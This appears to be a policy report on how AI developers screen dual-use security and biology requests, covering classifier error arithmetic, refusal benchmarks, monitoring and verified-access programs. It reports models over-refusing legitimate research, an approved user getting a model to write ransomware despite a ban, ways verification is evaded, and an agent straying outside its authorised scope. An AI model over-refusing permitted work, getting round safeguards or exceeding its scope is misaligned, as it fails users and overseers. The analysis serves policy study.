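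Ransomware is easy to classify because its code encrypts a victim's files and demands money, which makes its purpose clear. When someone writes a working exploit to prove a bug, the code doesn't show that purpose. The maintainer with the crashing image program needs such an exploit to show that the crash is dangerous. Under the July rules, her request was high-risk dual use, so Anthropic would have blocked it until she applied and was approved.

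Under the December rules, the lowest level of verified access covers "vulnerability triage and validation", while exploit development belongs to the next level, which only organizations can join. The maintainer would be doing both, since she validates the flaw by writing the exploit. If she works alone, she can't apply for the higher level, so whether she gets her proof depends on how the safeguards treat a request that fits both descriptions.

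By default, OpenAI comes close to banning proof-of-concept exploits. In the company's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for them under the standard safeguards and 92% under OpenAI's verified access for defenders. The model has the skill to write these exploits, and the safeguards account for nearly all of the difference.

Drawing the line here is defensible because blocking the exploit hinders an intruder more than a maintainer. A maintainer can often repair a crash once she understands its cause, whereas an intruder who has only an explanation still has to build the attack. The line also depends on something visible in the text, unlike a rule about the user's purpose. The drawback is that without the exploit, the maintainer can't tell which crash to fix first. Anthropic's division makes sense as a default for unverified users, but it depends on maintainers being able to get verified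 quickly.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly legitimate requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer receives 10 million requests and one in 10,000 is malicious, which makes 1,000 malicious requests and 9,999,000 legitimate ones. A classifier that blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones would block 950 malicious requests and 99,990 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in 100 blocked requests would be malicious.

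In general, if *m* is the malicious share of requests, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags:

share of blocks that are right = *cm* / (*cm* + *f*(1 − *m*))

| Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | Right blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
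| 0.01% | 950 | about 1,000 | 49% |

Catching more attackers barely raises the share of blocks that are correct. If the classifier caught all 1,000 malicious requests with a 1% false-flag rate, that share would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. The false-flag rate matters far more because almost all requests are legitimate.

A classifier scores each request, and the developer sets the threshold above which it blocks. Raising the threshold reduces false blocks but also lets more malicious requests through. The developer therefore needs a better classifier to move to a lower row of the table, with fewer false blocks and 95% of malicious requests still caught.

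The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a classifier screens 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. At one setting it catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate ones, and at a stricter setting it catches 99% and wrongly blocks 1%. The stricter setting stops 40 more malicious requests but makes 89,991 more false blocks, or about 2,250 for each extra catch. It is worth using only if a missed malicious request does more than about 2,250 times the harm of a false block. The stricter setting's overall ratio, about 101 false blocks for every correct one, understates this tradeoff because it includes requests that the looser setting would also have blocked.

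A ratio of thousands to one may well be justified for detailed help with a pandemic pathogen. It is hard to defend for a request to check whether a known bug is exploitable, because other defenses remain and the person asking is usually trying to fix something. Developers should therefore set a separate threshold for each category of request.

The arithmetic also explains why both companies use a second check. If a fast first check works at the 1% rate above, it sends 100,940 flagged requests to a slower, better classifier. If that classifier confirms 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones, it makes about 900 correct blocks and 1,000 false ones while processing only about 1% of the traffic. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the second check is likely to flag the same legitimate requests as the first.

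Anthropic measured a block rate of 0.05%, which would mean 5,000 blocks in 10 million requests. At the hypothetical misuse rate of one request in 10,000, only 1,000 of those 10 million requests would be misuse, so at least four in five blocks would be false. If misuse is more common than that, the minimum share of false blocks would be lower.

False blocks also fall unevenly across users. Suppose that 1% of the 10 million requests come from security professionals and biologists whose ordinary work resembles misuse, and that nearly all of the 9,999 false blocks in the table's middle row fall on them. About one in ten of their requests would be blocked, while most other users would see no blocks. This concentration also weakens account review. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 100 requests has about a 1 in 6,600 chance of getting three or more false flags, so three flags would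 be strong evidence of misuse. But a security researcher with a false-flag rate of one in ten would get about ten false flags from the same number of requests.

### What blocked users reported

In April 2026 security researchers began to complain that Claude Code was refusing work it had done days before. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, collected several cases. Tim Becker got the same error every time he tried to resume an exploit development session. Once something in a conversation had triggered the safeguard, even a simple follow-up might fail, and the researcher had to start over. One person called this "absolutely obnoxious". A developer known as Theo found that Claude Code would not analyze its own source code.

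Anthropic's safeguards blocked Helton, who works in security, after he asked for interesting patterns in some new configuration options of git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code. A few days after he applied for verification, Anthropic approved him for dual-use work but still prohibited ransomware. He reports that Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware for him. This is one person's demonstration, and he does not show that the code would have worked in an attack. But if his account is right, the same safeguards blocked a harmless question and allowed ransomware, which Anthropic prohibits.

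Complaints like these can't establish how often false blocks happen, since people seldom post about requests that succeed. They do show how a false block can disrupt a long programming session. An agent may send the model hundreds of requests during one job. If, for illustration, each request had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being falsely blocked, a job of 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one false block. False blocks may also cost users money. A guide for affected users by yurukusa, an independent operator of Claude Code, explained in June how to claim back the usage consumed by a false block and restart. The guide is partisan, though its examples (flashing one's own circuit boards, auditing one's own systems) are the kind of work that a classifier could easily mistake for an intrusion.

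Becker also objected that the blocks do not stop serious attackers, who he said run their own models and would not waste an unknown flaw by revealing it to Anthropic. That may be true of someone who already holds a valuable zero-day, but it is wrong as a general claim, because the state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 had used Anthropic's Claude Code. His objection will become stronger as open-weight models improve.

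Anthropic has conceded much of the complaint. When it introduced the new protections, it warned on its help page that they might flag legitimate defensive work, and it offered a form for requesting an exemption. By July it had admitted that it would sometimes turn down eligible applicants and that approved users might still be blocked. The December page has a similar warning. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", although the message Helton received said his request appeared to violate that policy. OpenAI made a comparable admission about GPT-6.2.

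Claude Fable 5 came out in June, and its developer cut its biology blocks by 85% that August. This is the clearest case of a developer later judging its own threshold too strict. Developers have an incentive to launch with a cautious setting because they can loosen it quickly but cannot take back an answer. Scientists face unnecessary blocks in the meantime, which in this case lasted two months.

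### Measuring both errors in biology

A model that refuses every request will score perfectly on a test that contains only dangerous ones. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio therefore tested both whether models refuse hazardous biology requests and whether they answer benign ones. Fifteen subject experts with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts, and reviewers had to approve each prompt unanimously.

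The prompts fall into three sets. The most dangerous set has 249 prompts on topics such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, and the researchers think models should refuse these for almost everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research that a verified scientist might need but an ordinary user should not get. The remaining 144 are benign, though many are deliberately close to the boundary, such as a general or widely known question about a risky subject. The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models, and three smaller models voted on whether each response contained the substance of what was requested.

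The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous prompts, and most answered more than 98% of the benign ones. The table also includes two OpenAI models that SecureBio tested separately, with their safeguards on, for the GPT-6 Astra card.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
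| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | close to 100% |

The Claude models refused hazardous prompts at high rates, but they also refused benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly a quarter of the benign prompts. It would probably refuse a smaller share of a biologist's ordinary questions, because the benign set contains far more borderline material than ordinary work does, and the wrong refusals were concentrated in that material. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a milder form of this tradeoff, refusing 16.7 percentage points more of the hazardous prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol and answering 3.7 points fewer of the benign ones.

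Marshall and colleagues argue that more safety need not make a model less useful, and they have one good example. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the hazardous prompts in the original run and 73.5% when they tested it again on July 2, while its answers to benign prompts hardly changed. Nearly all of its refusals in the later run came from filters outside the model, whereas none had in the original run. Adding a classifier evidently improved screening a great deal with little loss of usefulness. But no model in the study combined a refusal rate above 90% with the near-perfect benign scores common among models that refused less, so reaching that rate still seems to make a model less useful.

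In the same repeat test, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% over a few weeks, and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Of the four models retested, only Claude Opus 4.8 held steady. Developers can change their safeguards without releasing a new model, so a result from May might not describe the product in July.

One theme, which the researchers keep anonymous for safety, accounted for 42 to 45% of the hazardous prompts that each of the four strictest models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. Older models can be much more permissive across themes. Claude Sonnet 4, which Claude Code had recommended to users with repeated cybersecurity blocks, refused only 28.1% of the hazardous biology prompts. Switching users to such a model is safe only if it lacks the dangerous skill, because it refuses too few hazardous requests.

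BioTIER records whether a model answers but does not check whether the answer is correct or useful, so a wrong answer to a dangerous question scores the same as a working protocol. The prompts are single, plainly worded questions, so a high score does not show that a model would resist jailbreaks or respond safely in a long conversation. The right response to the 149 dual-use prompts is a matter of policy. If a developer thinks the public should have some of this material, its model would score poorly for following the developer's own rules.

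A second test of both errors, BioSecBench-Refusal, gives models longer research tasks, some with a concealed hazard. The company LatchBio ran the tests, and xAI announced that its Grok 4.6 had refused dangerous tasks more reliably than any other leading system. Grok 4.6 still refused only 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed only 64.8% of the routine ones. Hazards appear to be much harder for models to recognize inside a long task than in a direct question.

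### Why monitoring needs stored data

Monitoring requires stored records, while a classifier can screen each request as it arrives without storing it. If an attacker asks for one harmless-looking step a day for a month, only someone with the month's record can see the pattern. Reviewers also need to read the content that triggered a flag to determine whether the flag was false. Anthropic therefore requires data retention from members of its verification program, with limited exceptions.

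This conflicts with *zero data retention*, an arrangement many businesses have bought under which the developer does not keep their prompts and answers. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, its application form at the time, excluded these organizations from adjusted safeguards. In July, the company suggested that they set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. Amazon's Bedrock service, through which some customers use Claude, does not support human review of safety flags, and by December Anthropic still offered the program there only to organizations with an exemption.

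OpenAI's monitoring has a similar gap. The company runs a separate system that looks for GPT-6 Astra acting outside its user's instructions, but some requests reach this system without an identifier tying them to a conversation. The system can still raise an alert about such a request, but it can't connect these requests into a sequence or pause the work automatically.

The loss of privacy is greatest for the people whom verification is supposed to help. A security team's stored conversations may describe unpatched flaws and the exploits that prove them, and a laboratory's may contain unpublished results. A thief who obtained the security team's conversations could learn which systems to attack and how. The developer's reviewers may also read some of the stored conversations, which a penetration tester's contract with a client might forbid. An organization with strict duties of confidentiality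 may have to choose between meeting those duties and using the better tool.

Some measures make monitoring less intrusive. OpenAI lets companies that build on its models attach an identifier to each of their users, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole application. The identifier must stay the same for each user but need not be a name. Anthropic is preparing a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which eligible organizations would store the retained data in cloud systems they control instead of leaving it with Anthropic. A customer could tamper with the record of its own conduct, so the scheme suits organizations that Anthropic already has good reason to trust. Meanwhile, organizations exempt from data retention for Claude Fable or Mythos can use the verification program for internal work without having their data retained, which makes Anthropic much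 less able to detect misuse by them that is spread over time.

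## Verified access for security work

If a maintainer and an intruder type the same request, a classifier receives identical text, and monitoring can distinguish them only after one does something suspicious. Verified access adds facts about the user, which the developer checks before any sensitive request arrives.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a general version. The developer sorts sensitive answers into categories, decides which credential unlocks each one, and refuses ambiguous requests from anyone who lacks it. The case for doing this in security work rests on four premises:

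1. The wording of a request seldom reveals its purpose.
2. A person's identity and record carry information about that purpose.
3. A developer can check both at a cost that it and its users can bear.
4. A developer can watch approved users and remove those who abuse their access.

The first premise is again that a maintainer and an intruder can make the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched the company's program, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". Verification is meant for ambiguous requests like this one, not for ransomware and similar work that Anthropic forbids regardless of who asks.

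Wybitul notes that a one-time identity check from a commercial service costs under $2. Wybitul also argues that honest users lose nothing if a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, because anyone who declines the check is simply refused as before. This is right about honest users, but it doesn't show that the policy is safe, because an attacker who passes the check gets help that the developer used to refuse everyone. Wybitul expects that strict enough checks would deter the overwhelming majority of attackers, but the paper is a proposal and did not test this.

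### What a check does to the odds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 legitimate users and 100 malicious ones apply for access. The odds that an applicant is malicious are 1 to 100. If 60% of the legitimate applicants pass verification but only 2% of the malicious ones do, the developer approves 6,000 legitimate users and two malicious ones. The odds that an approved user is malicious are then 1 to 3,000, thirty times lower. In general:

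odds after approval = odds before × P(pass, if malicious) / P(pass, if legitimate)

Here the last fraction is 0.02 / 0.60, or 1/30. The odds fall thirtyfold however many malicious people apply, but the final odds still depend on that number. If attackers hear about the program and 500 of them apply, ten get through.

A check this informative can still reject many legitimate applicants, 4,000 in this example. If the developer could approve 90% of them without admitting more attackers, the odds would fall forty-fivefold instead of thirtyfold. Safety would improve only modestly, but 3,000 more defenders would have the tool.

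The thirtyfold figure compares verified access with opening the capability to every applicant. Compared with refusing everyone, verified access lets in two attackers and 6,000 defenders. It is worth doing if the attackers cause less harm than the defenders prevent, so the average attacker must cause less than 3,000 times the harm that the average defender prevents. That is probably true when the capability is proving that a known bug is exploitable. It may well be false for tools that could shut down a power grid, so a developer has reason to make its checks stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous.

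*Differential access* extends this reasoning into a strategy for shaping who gets advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. It takes three forms, depending on the capability's risk. A developer *promotes access* to low-risk capabilities by releasing the tool widely and helping important defenders adopt it. The developer *manages access* to riskier ones, giving more to users who can keep the tool secure and whose work protects many others. For the most dangerous, the developer *denies by default* and admits only a few defenders under close supervision.

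A managed scheme might give makers of operating systems nearly full access. Startups and independent researchers might be able to use AI to write proof-of-concept exploits but not to plan attacks on targets they name, while everyone else would keep the default limits. In this view, restricting access can also harm security, because states and thieves may obtain similar tools before most defenders have had a chance to prepare.

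### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, as revised on October 6, 2026, is a managed scheme that comes close to denying access by default at the highest level.

| Level | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person |
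| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, imitating real attackers, building offensive tools and exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations | Up to 25 |

All three levels include Claude Mythos, so a lone maintainer on a paid plan can get Anthropic's approval to use it, though not for everything it can do. The program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic forbids extortion, destruction and denial-of-service attacks at every level. It also forbids election interference and physical damage, which matters most at the top level, where approved teams test systems such as power grids and aircraft software.

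Anthropic's evidence requirements get stricter with each level. For Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both also describe their security work. Anthropic aims to answer in two days.

Applicants for Red Team Access must show a record of security work as well as prove their identity. A testing firm can qualify with one strong credential in its own name, such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for a flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without one needs at least a year of registration, two testers with offensive security certificates, public information about its services, and a recent document showing work for a client. A company's in-house team must show that the company has a real security program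 and that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to finish these reviews in two weeks but says high demand is making them take longer.

Approved organizations must also protect the access they receive. Until December 15, Defense Access requires them to use a second login factor and to replace their API keys, the passwords that let software use the model, at least every seven days. After that date, the second factor must be one that a fake login page cannot capture, and long-lived keys are banned. The higher levels also require background checks, devices that the organization controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's console enforces some of these requirements, including the rules on keys, but Anthropic relies on the organization's own attestation for many others, including background checks.

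These approvals cover only work on an organization's own systems. A penetration testing firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs a second approval for that service. Under it, the firm's staff run the model, and clients see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Without this rule, an approved reseller could pass the capability on to people nobody had checked.

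Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the highest level, "in depth in collaboration with the US government", and applicants must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. In October Anthropic moved members of Project Glasswing to this level without new approval for current models. It was also working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad. The government can presumably judge threats to infrastructure better than an AI company can, but a European grid operator that applies must accept that a foreign government will help decide whether it may test its own defenses with the model.

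### OpenAI's program, and what happened when its models became more dangerous

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to have safeguards interfere less with their work, and security teams could request an invitation to use more permissive models. The company also committed $10 million in credits to security work.

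In April, OpenAI added access levels to the program. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the program would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users at the highest levels would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to examine compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI said it wanted to grant access by "clear, objective criteria" and to automate the decisions over time.

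Anthropic was then giving Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity". Even so, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted vendors, organizations and researchers.

OpenAI reorganized the program in August under Daybreak, its line of security products. Daybreak Blue was meant for most defenders and offered general models with looser filters. Daybreak Red offered models that OpenAI had trained for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, under each arrangement. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests under the usual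 safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

Blue made almost no difference here because it removed the filters around the model, and the model itself still refused. The test is OpenAI's own and contains only advanced requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helped with malware analysis or incident response. But it shows that a defender can pass an identity check and still get almost none of the most sensitive help. Many defenders were complaining of high refusal rates across the leading models at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

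A few days before the August reorganization, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. When it released the model in September, it gave some users more access to the model's security capabilities than others, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). By the end of November, OpenAI had settled on the following arrangement.

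| Model | No verified access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
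| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI says a few have Red as an exception. Verification therefore doesn't change how GPT-6.2 Astra responds to an independent researcher. Of the two companies, OpenAI had looked more open in April, but by December only Anthropic was offering verified individuals its newest model with looser safeguards. The companies rate their newest models differently, which may explain some of the reversal.

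GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI also rates Critical, is the most restricted model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that it completed 95% of the tasks in a remote-exploit test, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue refused them all. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber to select Red customers and tightened the checks around it. The model contacts OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behavior, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), and API customers can connect only from approved network addresses.

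In April 2025, Google offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental model for security work, free for research use to organizations and professionals it selected. This was closer to OpenAI's invitation-only level of February 2026 than to a program in which any defender can qualify by meeting published requirements.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and states

Verification establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it a month later, and approval makes the account more valuable to steal. The login rules address this risk. Since September 1, OpenAI has required individuals in Daybreak to use hardware security keys, which stop a thief who has only a password. Anthropic's seven-day limit on API keys means a leaked key soon stops working, although a week is plenty of time to use it.

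An employee can misuse her employer's access without stealing anything. Background checks and small teams reduce this risk, and at Anthropic's two higher levels an organization can add only members of the team it named in its application. But someone the employer trusted enough to put on that team can still misuse the access.

State-backed attackers are harder to screen out because they can set up a real company or recruit somebody inside one. Suppose five of the 100 malicious applicants in the earlier example work for a state and pass verification half the time, while the other 95 still pass 2% of the time. On average, 4.4 malicious users get through, and 2.5 of them work for the state. The odds still fall about fourteenfold, but state agents make up more than half of the approved attackers, compared with 5% of those who applied. Verification excludes most opportunists, so the attackers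 who get through are fewer but more capable on average.

For these users, the argument depends on monitoring and removal, which are weak against an attacker who wants a single exploit. Closing the account afterwards blocks further requests, but the attacker keeps the code. The developer can still warn the affected program's maintainers if it stored the conversation and someone reads it in time.

Helton, the security worker, says his approved account produced ransomware, which Anthropic prohibits. If he is right, loosening the safeguards for legitimate work also loosened them for work that was supposed to stay off limits. A developer that verifies its users still needs filters that block prohibited work for everyone, including verified users.

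Verifying a user also doesn't ensure that the user's agent will stay within the approved scope. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Cyber avoided services outside that scope 94.49% of the time without special instructions to do so, straying in about one test in 18. GPT-6 Cyber avoided them 99.93% of the time, straying in about one test in 1,400. An honest penetration tester using the older model could therefore have attacked someone else's system unintentionally.

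### Researchers whom the checks leave out

Independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies later fix, but both programs limit them to the lowest level of access because someone working alone from a personal laptop has few of the safeguards that an organization has. An organization can run background checks, supply controlled devices and have a manager approve each test. It also has a reputation and assets to lose if something goes wrong.

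Under Anthropic's rules, a firm can use one recent CVE credit in its name as its evidence for Red Team Access, but a freelance researcher with fifty credits cannot apply. If a record is evidence of purpose, fifty credits should count for more than a certificate of incorporation. The researcher could register a company, but the same person would still be using the model. A better rule would let individuals qualify on their record and ask them to work in an environment the developer hosts, which would replace the devices and network controls they lack.

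Attackers do not need approval to use an open-weight model. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use such models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's account of TechCrunch's reporting. Their argument is reasonable for exploit work, where Blue completed 2.0% of OpenAI's advanced requests. It is weaker for finding and patching flaws, which both companies allow without verification.

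A related problem is that gated tools tend to reach defenders who are already well equipped. To address this, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. This could help a water utility with little or no security staff. It doesn't raise the level of access a freelancer can get, because that is limited by eligibility.

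Applicants from some countries face a barrier that has little to do with their own conduct. In October, Anthropic listed the reasons why it might turn an organization down. They included the legal environment it works in, the risk that somebody would divert the capability, and the risk that an authority would compel the organization to hand over access. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. (The December version of the page no longer gives this list, so applicants now have less idea of what might count against them.)

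An honest company may still have no lawful way to refuse its government. Such an applicant's good record is weaker evidence, since it shows what the company chose to do and not what it could be forced to do. But its engineers can do nothing to improve their standing, and the software they maintain may run all over the world. Wybitul raises a milder version of the problem, in which researchers are honest and trusted but their country doesn't issue the certificate that the developer recognizes. The paper's remedy is for developers to work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, approve these researchers by hand. That would help with missing paperwork but not with government compulsion, where the sensible course is to offer the lower level of access and leave out the exploits.

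### What verification costs in privacy

The $2 price of an identity check doesn't account for the privacy users give up. Verification attaches a legal name to the conversations a developer stores, so a thief who obtained them would learn both what an unpatched flaw was and who was working on it. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks and recommends clear privacy policies and analysis tools that hide individual conversations from reviewers. Such tools are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's program, which by default requires that a person be able to read flagged conversations.

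Researchers who work under a pseudonym lose the most when access requires a photo ID. Some use a pseudonym because companies have threatened to sue them over flaws they reported, or because their own government would take an interest in their work. Their public record is sometimes excellent, but showing ID links it to a legal name they have carefully kept separate.

A developer could accept a researcher's record without requiring a real name. A pseudonym with ten years of credited findings takes years to build, so its owner has a lot to lose from a ban. The developer could not stop a banned person from returning under another name, though he would return without the record. That trade-off seems acceptable for checking flaws at the lowest level. It would be much harder to defend for exploit development, where the developer may need to tell the police who was using the account.

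### Who can take access away

Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw program access at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI approves applications case by case and warns that no purchase or contract guarantees access. A security team that relies on one of these models every day could lose access in the middle of an incident because the company misread its activity. Such mistakes are likely because ordinary security work triggers so many false alarms.

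Verified access also raises a commercial concern, because OpenAI sells its own tools for scanning code and preparing patches. A startup that wants to build a rival scanner on OpenAI's models needs OpenAI's permission to serve customers with the less restricted versions. Nothing in the record suggests that OpenAI has used this power against a competitor, but neither company has to explain its access decisions to outsiders, except where the US government takes part.

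The published safety policies do not fill this gap. The Next Web observed in August that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for what a model can do but not for who gets access to it. In April, OpenAI promised objective criteria, which would fill the gap if the company kept to them. But "select" is hardly an objective criterion for choosing GPT-6 Cyber's customers.

Developers need to be able to suspend access quickly. If an approved account starts attacking a hospital, the developer should cut it off within minutes, without holding a hearing first. That urgency doesn't justify leaving the user without reasons or a second opinion the following week. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant apply again after seven days, which helps someone who forgot a document, but Anthropic also decides the second application. A reviewer from outside the company could examine contested removals afterward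 without delaying emergency suspensions, and would also help the developer learn how often its suspicions were wrong.

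## Verified access for biological research

OpenAI and Anthropic give verified individuals some access for security work, but in biology they offer looser safeguards mainly to institutions, which can vouch for their staff and supervise the experiments.

An institution's best credential is its biosafety oversight. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, published a draft policy in its *Request for Comment* on federal and local oversight of laboratory work with biohazards. However, biosafety committees exist mainly to prevent accidents, so their approval shows that a laboratory can contain a virus but reveals less about why the laboratory wants one. Coverage is also uneven because the NIH guidelines at the center of US biosafety policy bind only institutions that accept NIH grants, as Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) point out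 in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*.

An affiliation can itself be a warning sign. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a user who asked Claude in May to draft a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic's classifiers flagged the request, and the user turned out to be affiliated with a military research institute. The user had an employer and a scientific project, which are most of what applicants have to show on a verification form.

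Some of the relevant capability lies outside chatbots. According to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), language models now give meaningful technical guidance on engineering pathogens, while biological design tools can design new proteins and predict how genetic changes will affect an organism. A design tool can be small enough for a university group to run on its own computers, where no AI company checks the user's account. Controls can therefore also be applied to the data used to train these tools and to orders for the DNA needed to make the molecules they design.

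### OpenAI's four routes

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Institutions request an application from their account representative, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponization. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

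Organizations without an existing contract can apply for trusted access to OpenAI's mainline models using the form in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organization's behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission, so a vaccine institute asking about virus cultures has a much easier case than a shipping company. Approved uses include vaccine development, genomics, public health work and supervised teaching.

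The conditions make the institution partly responsible for monitoring its own staff. They include channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person who oversees use of the program. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorized access. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over a use of the institution's credentials that broke the terms, unless the institution is a government body that cannot legally agree to this.

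This division of labor is sensible because a laboratory head is more likely than OpenAI to notice that a colleague is asking questions unrelated to her project. However, OpenAI relies heavily on the institution's account of its own controls, and a cautious university may decline to apply because of the liability.

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for biochemistry, genomics and related work, in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reports that the first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna and the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit. OpenAI reserves the model for organizations that do legitimate research, aim to improve human health, and have strong security and governance. A scientist therefore can't use GPT-Rosalind without verification, whereas the two programs for general models change how much help she gets.

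In May OpenAI added Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for developers of defensive tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites applications from academic groups, nonprofits, government-affiliated teams and mission-driven companies worldwide. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds systems that screen DNA orders. OpenAI also opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners with approved health or biodefense missions.

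| Route | Who can apply | What approval provides |
|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | More detailed dual-use answers |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organizations, with or without an earlier contract | Mainline models for approved biological work |
| GPT-Rosalind | Qualified organizations | OpenAI's specialized life-science model |
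| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified developers of defensive tools worldwide | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind and launch support |

Under OpenAI's June plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), approval does not cover designing, conducting or troubleshooting dangerous gain-of-function research, as US government policy defines it. The vaccine researcher whose respiratory virus cultures keep dying would probably get a detailed answer once OpenAI had approved her institute. If she wanted to make the virus more transmissible, the same approval should not get her help. Both projects begin with keeping the cultures alive, so OpenAI still has to judge what her questions are leading to.

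### What Anthropic and Google offer

In August 2026 Anthropic was still directing biologists and chemists to its Opus models, which are less capable than Fable. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explains that Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug development because of dual-use risk. The company was setting up a program with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants.

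By September this had become the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which vetted organizations could use Mythos 5.1, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1*. The article describes Fable's 85% cut in biology blocking as a reduction in false positives on benign medical queries, which helps explain why Fable could still obstruct biologists. A drug developer might have seen little change, even though someone asking about their own blood test would have noticed the improvement.

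Scientists outside the program have other options. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) introduced an app that brings common research tools together. Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* offered credits for Opus and other models approved for biology, and possible exemptions for projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers. But Opus is an imperfect fallback because Opus 4.7 refused about a fifth of the benign prompts in BioTIER.

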